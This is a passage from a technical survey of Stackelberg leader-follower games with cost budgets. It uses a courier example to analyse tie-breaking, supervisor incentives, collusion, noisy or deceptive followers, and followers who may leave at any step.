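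Rules that restrict the leader can also rule out a concession. Guo and colleagues study a defender who assigns patrols to fixed routes and an attacker who sees the probabilities and picks a target. In one example with a single patrol and four routes, the strong equilibrium gives the defender −1/3 if the attacker breaks a tie in her favour. She cannot make the favoured target his only choice by changing the probabilities slightly, because reducing coverage of that target also reduces coverage of another, which he then prefers. The best she can secure near the equilibrium is just below −2/3. A quite different mixture of routes secures almost −1/2, so the equilibrium value overstates what she can secure, and playing near the equilibrium is also a poor choice. If a patrol may skip any target on its route, she can avoid this problem by slightly reducing coverage of the favoured target alone.

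The simulations with several patrols covered ten settings, with 50 random games in each. Depending on the setting, the strong equilibrium overstated the payoff the defender could guarantee in 18% to 38% of the games, and in 4% to 14% another strategy would have guaranteed more. These percentages come from games between patrols and attackers, so they do not carry over to cost budgets. But they show that a theorem about almost all payoff tables gives little assurance when the leader's choices have a restrictive structure.

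#### Robust reward design

*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) studies a leader who uses a budget of rewards to influence a follower. The follower plans his own moves, and she can add rewards in certain places to draw him there. In the first example, he moves on a four-by-four grid with one goal worth 3 and another worth 2. She can place up to one unit of reward on a square on the way to the smaller goal, and she gets 1 if he passes through it. If she places the whole unit, both routes are worth 3 to him. She then gets 1 if he breaks the tie in her favour and 0 if he doesn't, and no other use of her budget does better.

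With a budget of 1.1 the problem would disappear, because she could place 1.05 and he would strictly prefer her route. Wu and colleagues prove a general result for the case where the leader earns reward at exactly the places where she can add it. There is an allocation that secures her best payoff however he breaks ties if and only if she can reach that payoff without spending the whole budget. If the allocation is a distance $c$ from the nearest tie, it also withstands misjudgements by the follower that add up to less than $c$.

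Another example has an extra gap between the obstacles on the grid. Each route then has a twin that always gives the follower the same payoff, so no allocation can give him a single best response. This does no harm if each route and its twin also give the leader the same payoff, because the follower can have several best responses as long as all of them suit her.

In reward design, the budget limits the reward the leader gives the follower, and she loses nothing by giving slightly more than the tie requires, if the budget allows it. The courier's budget limits the cost of her own actions, so leaving a margin reduces her own reward. Whenever the budget binds, a courier who can randomise has to choose between the full $V^*$ and certain acceptance.

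#### A bonus for accepting

The designer of the game can instead give the follower a small bonus for accepting. A courier who cannot randomise has plans that cost 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. With a bonus of 1, the follower's total payoff is 1 for accepting two fast trips and −1 for accepting three, so he strictly prefers to accept two and refuse three. He therefore accepts exactly the plans the budget allows and is never indifferent between accepting and refusing.

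With the same bonus, Theorem D.5 no longer needs its tie-breaking rule. There are only finitely many memoryless deterministic policies, so among those that exceed the budget there is a smallest excess. When the numbers in the problem are fractions, we can quickly calculate a lower bound on this excess and give the follower a bonus smaller than that bound. Guo and colleagues use the same kind of gap to show that their test is no harder than computing a strong equilibrium. If the leader can randomise, a bonus of $\varepsilon$ raises the enforced budget by $\varepsilon$, and she will use the extra budget.

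### What refusal is worth

If the courier's refusal payoff exceeds her best reward within the budget, she tries to be refused, as she did when the budget fell to 3. The designer may be unable to lower that payoff, for example because the courier has another job waiting that pays 9. The designer can instead pay her a fixed amount of more than 1 on acceptance. This works just as well, because two fast trips earn her 8 and the payment brings her total above 9.

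The budget the follower enforces depends on his payoff for refusing. If he gets $u$ by refusing, he accepts when $\nu-V_c(\pi)\ge u$, so the budget is $\nu-u$.

| Follower's refusal payoff | Budget he enforces | Courier's best plan | Her reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | no fast trips | 4 |
| 0 | 4 | two fast trips | 8 |
| −2 | 6 | three fast trips | 10 |
| −4 | 8 | four fast trips | 12 |

A refusal payoff of −2 could represent a supervisor who must justify every delivery he stops. He would rather accept a loss of 2 than refuse, so he allows three fast trips, at a cost of 6. At −4 he accepts everything, and the courier behaves as if there were no supervisor.

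The follower enforces the budget only if he loses it when he refuses. The first row shows an easy mistake, which is to give him the budget as money and let him keep whatever the courier does not spend. He then keeps all 4 if he refuses, so he turns down every plan that costs anything.

If the designer knows $u$, she can fix this by giving him $\nu+u$ rather than $\nu$ for accepting. If she knows only that $u$ is at least $u_{\min}$, giving him $\nu+u_{\min}$ is the cautious choice, because the budget he enforces will then never exceed $\nu$.

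Refusal can also cause harm. Suppose that the parcels contain medicine and that leaving them undelivered does damage of 7. If the follower receives the budget minus the cost whatever he decides, he gets $4-7=-3$ by refusing, so he accepts any plan that costs up to 7. The budget doesn't affect his decision because he receives it either way. The courier can exploit this by offering three fast trips, at a cost of 6. The follower accepts, although she could have made all the deliveries for 4 or less.

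The follower might instead leave the damage out of his payoff. He then enforces the budget on the plans he accepts, but each refusal does 7 damage, which is worse than three fast trips. Any guarantee about total cost therefore needs a way of stopping that stays within the budget.

Finally, the guarantee requires a refusal to stop the plan. If the courier carries out a refused plan anyway with probability $p$, a plan of four fast trips earns her $12p$ on average, which is more than the 8 she can earn with the follower's consent once $p$ is above two thirds. The follower still refuses the right plans, but his refusal no longer deters her, and the expected cost of the refused plan is more than 5.3.

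### What the follower sees

The follower sees only the courier's probabilities, so he accepts her when she tosses a coin before each trip, even though 5 runs out of 16 exceed the budget. If she had to toss all four coins in advance and show him the results, he would refuse those 5 runs and accept the other 11 (if he breaks ties in her favour). Her average reward would fall from 8 to 4.75 and the average cost from 4 to 2, and no run would cost more than 4. She would then do better to make two fast trips in every run, which earns 8.

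Showing him the results therefore loses her nothing at a budget of 4, but it lowers her payoff at a budget of 3. If he sees only the probabilities, she can make one fast trip and toss a coin to decide whether the second is fast, which earns 7 on average. If he also sees how the coin lands, he refuses whenever the second trip is fast, so her best plan is one fast trip, which earns 6. A follower who sees the drawn plan judges each deterministic plan on its own, so the leader cannot gain by averaging over them.

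*Planning with Participation Constraints* makes the same distinction for an agent who can quit, and shows how to convert one version to the other. The conversion adds a state to the model for each action, meaning "ready to take this action", in which the agent can still leave. When the follower decides at the start, the equivalent is to draw the whole plan first and give the follower a separate choice for each possible plan.

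Even then, the follower may see only the average cost. If the weather or the traffic affects the cost, a deterministic plan can also exceed the budget in some runs. To limit how often this happens, the designer can change the follower's penalty so that he loses 1 when the total cost first passes 4. The state then has to record the cost so far. If he receives $\delta$ for accepting, he accepts exactly when the probability of passing 4 is at most $\delta$.

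This limit differs from the original one and is not always stricter. At $\delta=0.1$ the follower refuses the coin tosses, whose cost exceeds 4 with probability 5/16. But he accepts a plan that makes two fast trips with probability 0.9 and four with probability 0.1. That plan earns 8.4 at an expected cost of 4.4, which is over the original budget.

A follower might also dislike risk. Sinha studies players who value an uncertain payoff $X$ at less than its average, for example at

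$$-\frac{1}{\theta}\log \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-\theta X}\bigr],$$

where a larger $\theta$ gives more weight to bad outcomes. Suppose that the weather, and not the courier, decides whether each trip costs 2 or nothing, with equal odds. The follower's average payoff is 0, but at $\theta=1$ he values the plan at about −1.7 and refuses it. In Sinha's model this caution applies only to chance events in the environment, and the players' own randomising still counts at its average. The same follower would accept the same odds if they came from the courier's coin.

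All this assumes that he knows her probabilities. If he has to estimate them from her past behaviour, a plan that uses the whole budget is a poor choice. Suppose he has seen 100 earlier trips by a courier who goes fast half the time, and he refuses if more than 50 of them were fast. He then refuses 46% of the time, and her average reward is about 4.3. With a longer record, the refusal rate approaches one half. If she goes fast only 40% of the time, he refuses less than 2% of the time, and her average reward is about 7.1. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) gives a general result of this kind. When the best commitment is random and the leader's payoff jumps at that point, she earns the ideal payoff from it only if the follower observes it perfectly. With any finite number of observations she earns less, and the loss does not shrink to zero as the number grows.

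### When no plan fits the budget

Suppose a toll adds 2 to the cost of every trip. Four slow trips now cost 8 and four fast ones 16, so the courier cannot keep to a budget of 4. The follower refuses whatever she proposes, and the budget holds if refusal stops her and adds no cost.

But the equilibrium still includes a plan, and nothing guarantees that it is safe. The leader gets 0 with any plan, so every plan is a best commitment, including the one that costs 16. An engineer who solved the game and used the leader's plan without checking the follower's response could end up running that one.

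A standard refinement makes this worse. Game theorists often require an equilibrium to be robust to small mistakes. *Quasi-Perfect Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2018) describes this aim for leader-follower games, and also the requirement that the commitment be optimal even in parts of the game that the players should never reach. If the follower accepts by mistake once in a thousand times, the courier is no longer indifferent. Her average payoff is a thousandth of what the plan earns, so she picks four fast trips, the plan with both the highest reward and the highest cost.

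A designer can find out in advance which case applies by computing the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve, as in the test for ties. If this cost is below the budget, a leader who can randomise can secure acceptance with a small concession. If it equals the budget, the outcome depends on how the follower breaks ties. If it is above the budget, the follower will refuse, and the designer can discard the leader's plan and decide whether to raise the budget or do without the deliveries.

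| Condition | What happens without it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The leader cannot revise her plan | She would make four fast trips, so the follower refuses everything | Bind enough of the route, or fine each extra fast trip by more than 2 |
| The follower breaks ties in her favour | She earns 6 without randomising and just under 8 with it; at a budget of zero she may earn nothing | Leave some slack, or pay him a small bonus for accepting |
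| Her refusal payoff is below her best reward within the budget | She proposes a plan that he will refuse | Lower that payoff, or pay her for acceptance |
| His refusal payoff $u$ is zero | He enforces a budget of $\nu-u$ | Pay him $\nu+u$ for accepting |
| Refusal stops the process at no cost | He accepts plans over the budget to avoid the cost of stopping, or she ignores him | Provide a reliable way to stop that is within the budget |
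| Expected cost is the right measure, and he knows her probabilities | Single runs exceed the budget, or he misjudges her plan | Charge him when a run first passes the budget; leave slack for errors of estimation |
| Some plan fits the budget | He refuses, and her unused plan may be the most costly one | Compute the lowest possible cost first, and discard any plan he refuses |

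## When the follower wants something else

The follower in the game of Dibangoye and colleagues enforces the budget because his payoff is the plan's slack if he accepts and 0 if he refuses. A supervisor with a bonus or a blind spot has a different payoff, and the equilibrium enforces the limit implied by that payoff, regardless of what the designer intended.

We can find the limit that actually applies by requiring the follower's true payoff to be at least 0. In the courier's game, $k$ fast trips out of four earn her $4+2k$ at a cost of $2k$, and the intended budget is 4.

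### Costs he does not count

Suppose that the follower counts only a fraction $\alpha$ of the cost, perhaps because an insurer pays the rest. His payoff is $\nu-\alpha V_c(\pi)$, so he accepts when

$$V_c(\pi)\le \frac{\nu}{\alpha}.$$

At $\alpha=2/3$ the courier can make three fast trips, and at $\alpha=1/2$ she can make all four, at a cost of 8. A follower who counts every cost twice has $\alpha=2$ and allows only one fast trip.

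A designer who knows $\alpha$ can pay the follower $\alpha\nu$ instead of $\nu$. If she knows only that $\alpha$ is at least $\alpha_{\min}$, paying him $\alpha_{\min}\nu$ keeps the true cost within $\nu$, but may reduce the courier's earnings. With $\alpha_{\min}=1/2$, the follower receives 2. If he in fact counts the full cost, the courier makes one fast trip and earns 6 instead of 8.

Uneven errors do more damage. Suppose two fast routes each have a reward of 3 and a cost of 2 per trip, but the follower counts a cost of 3 for the main road and 1 for the back streets. His average over the two routes is correct. If the courier takes the back streets four times, the follower counts a total of 4 and accepts, but the true cost is 8. A leader who optimises will choose the actions the follower undercounts, so the follower's worst error matters more than his average error.

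The designer can cover such errors with a margin if she can bound them. If the follower undercounts each of $\ell$ steps by at most $\varepsilon$, the true total exceeds his count by at most $\ell\varepsilon$, so she can subtract that amount from the budget she gives him. Here $\ell\varepsilon$ equals the entire budget of 4, so the courier is left with four slow trips.

Audits can be cheaper. An inspector could measure the true cost of one trip in ten, chosen at random, and charge the follower ten times whatever he left out, so that his expected charge equals the true cost. This works on a follower who knows about the back streets but has not had to pay for them. A follower who is mistaken about the cost will keep accepting plans until he learns from the charges. One who dislikes risk may refuse plans that are within the budget, because a single audit can cost him a lot.

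### A stake in the reward

Now suppose that the company pays the supervisor a bonus of $w$ for each unit of reward that the courier earns. His payoff becomes $\nu-V_c(\pi)+wV_r(\pi)$, and he accepts when

$$V_c(\pi)\le \nu+wV_r(\pi).$$

The budget now grows with the reward. For the courier, the condition is

$$4-2k+w(4+2k)\ge 0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad k\le \frac{2(1+w)}{1-w}.$$

With $w=0.2$ the limit is exactly three fast trips, at a cost of 6. With $w=1/3$ it is four, and the supervisor refuses nothing. A supervisor who resents the courier's success has a negative $w$, and at $w=-0.2$ he allows only one fast trip.

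The designer can offset a known bonus by paying him less for accepting. With $w=0.2$ she should pay 2.4 instead of 4, because his total is then $3.2-1.6k$, which reaches 0 at two fast trips. In general she can pay him $\nu-wV^*$, where $V^*$ is the highest reward available within the budget. He then accepts when

$$V_c(\pi)-\nu\le w\,\bigl(V_r(\pi)-V^*\bigr).$$

This restores the budget if $w\lambda<1$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of cost at which the best policy within the budget also maximises $V_r-\lambda V_c$. For the courier, $\lambda=1$. When the budget binds, a policy that exceeds it can beat $V^*$ by at most $\lambda$ per unit of excess. The follower therefore gets back at most $w\lambda$ of each unit of excess cost, which is less than the whole unit, so he refuses.

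But a designer who knows $V^*$ has already solved the constrained problem. If she doesn't know it, she can instead use an upper limit on what any plan could earn, which is 12 for the courier. She then pays the follower 1.6, and he allows one fast trip.

Cancelling the bonus would be simpler, but a supervisor can have a stake in the reward without one. He may hope for promotion if his department makes more deliveries, or he may be waiting for one of the parcels.

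### Buying consent

A leader can also give the follower a stake by paying him. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, study leaders who commit both to a strategy and to payments that depend on the outcome. To make a follower choose a given action, the leader must pay him the difference between his best alternative and that action. In the accept-or-refuse game, the price of acceptance is therefore the amount by which the plan exceeds the budget, and she maximises

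$$V_r(\pi)-\max\{0,\;V_c(\pi)-\nu\}.$$

The leader can now exceed the budget by paying the follower 1 for each extra unit of cost, and she gains by doing so whenever that unit earns her more than 1 in reward. The courier exactly breaks even. Three fast trips earn her 10, of which she pays the follower 2, and four earn 12, of which she pays him 4, so she keeps 8 either way, the same as with two. If a fast trip earned 4 instead of 3, two fast trips would earn her 10 and four would earn 16. She would then make four, pay the follower 4, keep 12 and incur twice the budgeted cost. The follower loses nothing, but anyone else harmed by the cost receives no compensation.

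The designer can raise the price by multiplying all the follower's payoffs by $\kappa$. This does not affect which plans he accepts without payment, but the leader must now pay $\kappa$ for each unit of excess. With the better-paid fast trips, the courier gains 1.5 per unit of cost, so any $\kappa$ above 1.5 deters her. At $\kappa=2$, four fast trips would leave her only 8. For this to work, the designer must know how much a breach could be worth to the leader, and the follower must actually stand to lose $\kappa$ times the cost.

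#### Tirole's supervisor

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) analyses payments of this kind in a three-level organisation made up of a principal, a supervisor and an agent who does the work. In its main example, a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty, and a production engineer inspects a sample and reports to the principal. The principal can see only that the pieces have been delivered. If all payments are in the open, she can pay the engineer a fixed income, which gives him no reason to lie, and base the worker's pay on the engineer's report.

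This arrangement fails when hidden payments are possible. The worker and the engineer do best by sending whichever report brings them the most money in total and sharing the gain. The principal learns nothing from the report, so she would do better not to hire the engineer. Tirole notes that this is an extreme case, because a supervisor may still be useful if the principal can observe something else related to quality. He also finds that hidden payments do no harm if a supervisor who is indifferent to risk bears the whole financial outcome.

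The follower in Theorem D.5 is like the supervisor in that exception because he bears the full cost of the plan, so a bribe has to cover the excess. The engineer on a fixed income loses nothing by making a false report, so a small favour may be enough to bribe him. A salaried supervisor in charge of a company's budget is therefore much cheaper to bribe than the follower in the proof.

The favour is often not money. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in a French accounting agency and in the state tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their workers and had less trouble on the shop floor in return. Defence contractors gave jobs to officials who had dealt with them. A courier could deliver the supervisor's own parcels first. If the supervisor values such favours at $B(\pi)$, he accepts plans that cost up to $\nu+B(\pi)$.

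Organisations can forbid payments between supervisor and agent, but Tirole points out that other favours are harder to stop, because a contractor can say that it hired an official for his talent. He suggests using outside auditors and moving supervisors often, since people who deal with each other for years find it easier to return favours. Auditors can be corrupted too, and he observes that a special force to police the police does not solve everything.

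He also expects organisations to replace the supervisor's judgement with rules. *Preventing Collusion Through Discretion* (1996) argues instead that giving middle managers more discretion can prevent collusion between them and the workers when the parties hold private information. For a cost budget, the obvious rule is to reject every plan whose calculated cost is too high. That leaves nobody to bribe, but a designer who can calculate the cost reliably enough to apply this rule doesn't need the follower.

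*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a deal in which the agent pays the supervisor in advance to stop monitoring. The courier would save nothing with such a deal if the follower bears the cost. The follower can predict that she will make four fast trips if he doesn't read her plan, so he would want at least 4 for not reading it.

### More than one limit

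Suppose that each fast trip also makes half a unit of noise, and that noise has its own budget of 4. If one follower receives both slacks added together, his payoff is

$$(4-2k)+\Bigl(4-\frac{k}{2}\Bigr)=8-2.5k,$$

so he accepts three fast trips. The original cost is then 6, which is 2 over its budget, but the noise is only 1.5 and the unused noise budget makes up the difference. In general, a follower who receives the sum of several slacks enforces only the sum of the limits.

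Two followers, each with one slack and the power to veto the plan, enforce both limits. Neither will accept a plan that breaks his own limit if his vote decides the outcome. With this arrangement, the courier makes two fast trips. But if both followers vote at once, it is also an equilibrium for both to refuse, even if the plan would benefit both, because neither gains anything by accepting when the other refuses.

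In this second equilibrium, the leader loses her reward, but no plan that exceeds a budget gets through. Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid it by assuming that followers who move simultaneously play the equilibrium that is best for the leader. A designer can instead have the followers decide in turn. For example, a plan with one fast trip gives the first follower a slack of 2 and the second a slack of 3.5. Once the first has accepted, the second gets 3.5 if he accepts and 0 if he refuses, so he accepts. The first foresees this and chooses between 2 and 0, so he accepts as well. With two fast trips, the first follower's slack is 0, so his acceptance again depends on how he breaks ties.

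Separate vetoes work only if the followers cannot pay each other. Three fast trips give the first follower a payoff of −2 and the second a payoff of 2.5. The second can pay 2 to the first for accepting and still gain 0.5. If such payments are possible, the followers will accept any plan whose summed slack is positive, the same condition that the single follower enforced.

One follower could enforce both limits if he could object to either one separately. He would get 0 for accepting, and for objecting to a limit he would get the amount by which the plan exceeds it, so he would accept only if the plan exceeded neither. The designer could measure the excess without doing the damage by running the plan in a simulation after each objection. But the leader must not be able to tell the simulation from the real deliveries, or she would commit to slow trips in the simulation and fast trips in the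 real deliveries.

### A follower who makes mistakes

So far the follower has always chosen the option that pays him more. Under quantal response, a common model of error, he is only more likely to choose it. In the logistic version, he accepts a plan with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\nu-V_c(\pi))}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. At $\beta=0$ he tosses a coin. The table shows how often he accepts each of the courier's plans and what she earns on average, counting 0 for a refusal.

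| Fast trips | Slack | Chance of acceptance, β = 1 | Average reward, β = 1 | Chance of acceptance, β = 0.1 | Average reward, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 98% | 3.93 | 60% | 2.39 |
| 1 | 2 | 88% | 5.28 | 55% | 3.30 |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 4.00 | 50% | 4.00 |
| 3 | −2 | 12% | 1.19 | 45% | 4.50 |
| 4 | −4 | 2% | 0.22 | 40% | 4.82 |

At $\beta=1$ the noise makes her cautious, and she chooses one fast trip. At $\beta=0.1$ his answer depends so little on the plan that she asks for all four fast trips, and if he accepts, the cost is double the budget. Her plan starts to exceed the budget when $\beta$ falls below about 0.2.

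The average cost at $\beta=0.1$ is only 3.2 if we include the times the follower refuses. He accepts a plan over the budget less than half the time, so its average cost is less than half its full cost. If some plan cost more than twice the budget, the average could exceed the budget too.

#### Margins against noise

Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, apply the same model to an attacker who chooses a target in a computer network that the defender has protected with decoys. They prove that a logistic follower splits exact ties evenly at every level of noise, so a leader who relies on a favourable tie gets only the average of the tied outcomes. For two fast trips, the courier would get 8 under the strong convention, but only 4 against a logistic follower, however large $\beta$ is.

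They also prove that the leader's best payoff approaches its strong Stackelberg value as the noise vanishes, if she can get as close as she likes to that value with commitments to which the follower has a single best response. A courier who can randomise has such commitments, because she can leave a little slack. Her best margin shrinks as the follower becomes more accurate:

| β | Best slack to leave | Average reward |
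|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 | 5.33 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 7.47 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 7.92 |

With a budget of zero, she can't leave any slack, and the condition fails. Even a nearly perfect follower accepts four slow trips only half the time, so she earns 2 instead of 4.

Rahman and colleagues used two model networks with real software vulnerabilities to test commitments designed for a noisy attacker. These commitments beat the strong Stackelberg ones by 46% to 175% in all 144 scenarios in which the defender misjudged the attacker and in all 25 other settings of the game. Much of the advantage came from ties between interchangeable machines. The attackers were simulated, but a binding budget creates the same kind of tie.

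#### Making refusal more reliable

In those experiments the margin protects the leader. For the designer of a budget, a very noisy follower is also a problem because it does not deter the leader. If the logistic model is right, multiplying the follower's payoffs by ten has the same effect as raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1, and the courier goes back to one fast trip. Human supervisors may not become more careful so predictably when the stakes rise.

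The designer could also ask more followers. If 101 of them each have $\beta=0.1$ and the majority decides, they accept one fast trip about 84% of the time and three fast trips about 16% of the time. The courier then does best with one fast trip, almost as if she faced a single follower with $\beta=1$. This works only if the followers make mistakes independently, because 101 followers who all misread the same line of the plan are no better than one.

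Fining the courier for each refused plan works less well. At $\beta=0.1$ the fine has to be slightly more than 10 before she prefers two fast trips to three. But he also refuses half of the plans with two fast trips, so she loses about 1 on average and would rather not work at all.

### Preferences the leader does not know

The leader may know that the follower makes no mistakes without knowing what he wants. Suppose that with probability $q$ he accepts any plan that costs up to 8, and otherwise he enforces the budget of 4. Economists call these two possibilities his types. Two fast trips earn the courier 8 for certain, while four earn her $12q$ on average. If $q$ is below 2/3, the chance of meeting the strict type keeps her within the budget even when the follower is lenient. At $q=3/4$ she commits to four fast trips, and the average cost is 6.

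#### Learning what he will accept

A leader who faces the same follower repeatedly can learn what he wants. If she knows how he counts costs and she can randomise, she only has to find his budget. She can halve the range with each proposal, so ten proposals are enough to locate a budget between 0 and 8 to within 0.01.

Noise slows this down but does not prevent it. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2025) studies a leader who chooses the actions that she expects will reveal most about a quantal follower's cost function, and proves that her estimates converge to the truth. With logistic acceptance, she learns most about the budget from a single answer when the follower is equally likely to accept or refuse, which happens for plans at the edge of what he allows. *Actions Speak What You Want* (2023) develops a method for learning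 a follower's rewards from his logistic choices in games with many steps.

A leader who learns this way discovers the budget the follower actually enforces, including any bonus or blind spot the designer missed. An error in the follower's payoff may be harmless while nobody knows about it, but it is unlikely to stay harmless.

Learning can be very slow when a new follower arrives each round and the leader knows nothing about the possible payoffs. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the leader loses compared with one who knew the best commitment from the start. If she sees only the followers' actions, then for any learning method there are games with a small, fixed number of actions and types in which she loses on the order of $2^{2L}$, where $L$ is the number of bits needed to write down a payoff.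 For 32-bit payoffs, that is about $2^{64}$.

In the proof, the only profitable commitments lie in a tiny region, and nothing the leader sees outside that region helps her find it. If she also learns each follower's type after he acts, her loss grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of rounds.

Accept-or-refuse games are much easier if the types differ only in their budgets and the leader knows the cost function. The follower is then at least as likely to accept a lower-cost plan as a higher-cost one, so the leader can use each answer to decide whether to search among higher-cost or lower-cost plans.

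#### A follower who pretends

All these methods assume that the follower's choices reveal what he wants. If he knows that the leader is learning from him, he may behave like someone else. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a ranger who can patrol one of two areas and a poacher who attacks one of them. The poacher is equally likely to be type A or type B, and type A gains more than type B from a successful attack on the first area. The ranger's best strategy against type A is to patrol the first area three quarters of the time, which gives him a payoff of 0. Her best strategy against type B is to divide her time equally between the areas. If a type A poacher behaves like type B, she patrols the first area less, and his payoff rises to 1.

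If both types were honest, the ranger would get 0.25 on average. If she ignores the deception, she gets 0. She can recover nearly all of the loss with a menu that sets out how she will respond to each type. Against type B she still divides her time almost equally, but with a very slight tilt that makes him prefer to attack the second area. This lowers her payoff by 0.005 when she meets type B. A type A poacher posing as type B would now have to attack the second area too, which makes the pretence unprofitable. Her average payoff is then 0.2475.

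In other games, a leader who ignores deception can lose almost everything she could have secured. Gan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no fast method can always find a menu reasonably close to the best one. The problem becomes tractable if the leader may randomise over the strategies on the menu and requires that honesty be the best choice for each type. Deception can also help both players. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a follower who pretends to value cooperation reassures the leader enough for her to cooperate, and each loses 1 instead of 2.

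In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) let the follower invent any payoffs. By faking his responses, he can steer the leader to any outcome that gives her at least her maximin payoff, the amount she can guarantee herself whatever he does. He can compute his best invented payoffs in polynomial time. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) shows that he can also learn them with polynomially many reports, by reporting different payoffs and watching how the leader's commitment changes.

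Birmpas and colleagues open with an example that is effectively an accept-or-refuse game. The leader chooses a probability $x$. If the follower accepts, she gets $x$ and he gets $1-x$. If he refuses, she gets nothing and he gets $\alpha$. She should choose $x=1-\alpha$, which leaves him with $\alpha$. But if he pretends that refusal is worth 1 to him, she chooses $x=0$ and he gets everything.

The courier's follower can do the same by refusing every plan with a fast trip, as if the budget were 0. A courier who believes him makes four slow trips and earns 4 instead of 8, while the follower's slack rises from 0 to 4. This follower has exactly the payoff that the designer intended, but it rewards him for all unspent budget. He therefore wants the lowest cost he can get, and the budget is only the most he will accept.

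This kind of deception wastes reward but does not raise the cost. A lenient follower has the same motive to seem strict. Even with a bonus of 0.2 for each unit of the courier's reward, he prefers four slow trips to three fast ones. Offering a menu of plans does not help the courier identify the follower's type, because every type that is made worse off by each extra unit of cost prefers the plan with the lowest cost.

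With side payments, the same pretence can lead to a breach of the budget. If a fast trip earns the leader 4, the follower can claim that he will refuse everything unless she gives him almost all of her reward. He then gains more from her fast trips than they cost him, so he wants her to make four of them.

The designer's main defence is to publish the follower's payoff, which she wrote. If the courier knows that the follower gains by accepting any plan under the budget, she need not take his threats to refuse one seriously in a single round. Over many rounds, the follower may still refuse good plans to build a reputation for strictness, and publishing his official payoff does not reveal his private interests to the courier.

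## Followers who may leave at any step

A follower who decides only at the start cannot respond to later events, but many real overseers can. A supervisor may halt a job he approved that morning, and a customer may cancel a subscription. *Planning with Participation Constraints*, the study with the ride-hailing driver, introduced a model of such followers. *Efficient Algorithms for Planning with Participation Constraints* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2022) then gave the first exact method that solves the model quickly.

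Before each step, the follower can only stay or end the process, and once he ends it, neither player receives anything more. His decision depends on his onward utility, the payoff he expects from the present point to the end. If $h$ is the history so far and $s$ the current state, his onward utility is

$$u_F(h,s)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,r_F(s,a)+u_F(h',s')\,\bigr],$$

where $h'$ adds $s$ and $a$ to the history, and $u_F$ is 0 once the process is over. The leader wants the highest expected reward from a policy that satisfies

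$$u_F(h,s)\ge 0\quad\text{for every history } h \text{ and state } s.$$

In the accept-or-refuse game, the inequality has to hold only at the start.

### The order of the trips

In the earlier example, the courier has four trips and a budget of 4. With a share of 1 per trip, the follower gains 1 from a slow trip and loses 1 from a fast one. The table gives the follower's onward utility before each trip.

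| Plan | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 | Trip 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast, fast, slow, slow | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| fast, slow, fast, slow | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| slow, slow, fast, fast | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| slow, slow, slow, fast | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The follower would accept all four plans at the start. He stays to the end of the first two, which earn the courier 8. In the third, he leaves after two trips, when he has gained 2 and the courier has earned 2. His onward utility is already negative before the second trip, but he takes that slow trip because he can leave afterwards. The two slow trips would count as savings under a budget, but the follower has already taken them and has only two losses left to come.

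The follower stays for the first plan in the table, which costs 4, but leaves the last plan before its one fast trip, even though that plan costs only 2. No limit on total cost would allow the first plan and forbid the last, so an exit right is not equivalent to a stricter budget.

The follower's right to leave doesn't reduce the courier's earnings here, because she can put the fast trips first. Suppose instead that the fast road opens only for the last two trips. If the follower decides only once, at the start, the courier can make both of those trips fast and earn 8. If the follower can leave at any step, the courier's best plan is slow, slow, fast, slow, which earns 6.

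The courier who works forever, with $\gamma=0.9$ and a budget of 10, has a similar problem. The follower accepted her plan to alternate trips, starting with a slow one, but after that first trip the rest of the plan is worth −0.53 to him, so he leaves. She can keep him by choosing each trip with a fair coin toss, provided he doesn't see the result. His onward utility is then always 0, and she earns 20, the most that any plan within the budget can earn.

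### When the allowance arrives

If the follower decides only once, at the start, the designer can simply pay him the whole budget of 4 when he accepts. This fails if he can leave at any step. He still accepts the same plans, but after the payment a slow trip gives him 0 and a fast trip gives him −2, so he leaves before the first fast trip and keeps the money. The courier can then make only slow trips, and she earns 4.

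In general, the follower stays as long as the expected remaining cost is no more than the remaining allowance. If the designer pays in equal shares, the remaining allowance falls by 1 with each trip, so fast trips have to come early. If the designer instead pays all 4 when the last trip is completed, the remaining allowance stays at 4 until then, so the courier can make her two fast trips at any point.

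Payment on completion doesn't quite restore the original budget, because the follower may learn from a chance outcome partway through that the remaining cost is higher than he expected. Suppose the courier tosses one coin and makes either four fast trips or none. The expected cost is 4, so the follower accepts. If the first trip is fast, he knows that three more will follow at a total cost of 6, so he leaves.

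A fee for leaving can have the same effect as late payment. A follower who receives 4 on acceptance but must return it if he leaves early faces the same choice as one who is paid 4 at the end. Zhang and colleagues describe a commercial version, in which cable networks offer a low rate for the first 6 or 12 months and charge a fee to customers who leave during that time. The fee discourages customers from leaving but also makes them less willing to sign up, so the network has to balance the two effects.

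### Why the leader needs memory and chance

In a CMDP, the best memoryless policy does as well as any policy with memory. If the follower can leave at any step, however, the best memoryless policy may get no reward even when a policy with memory would get a lot.

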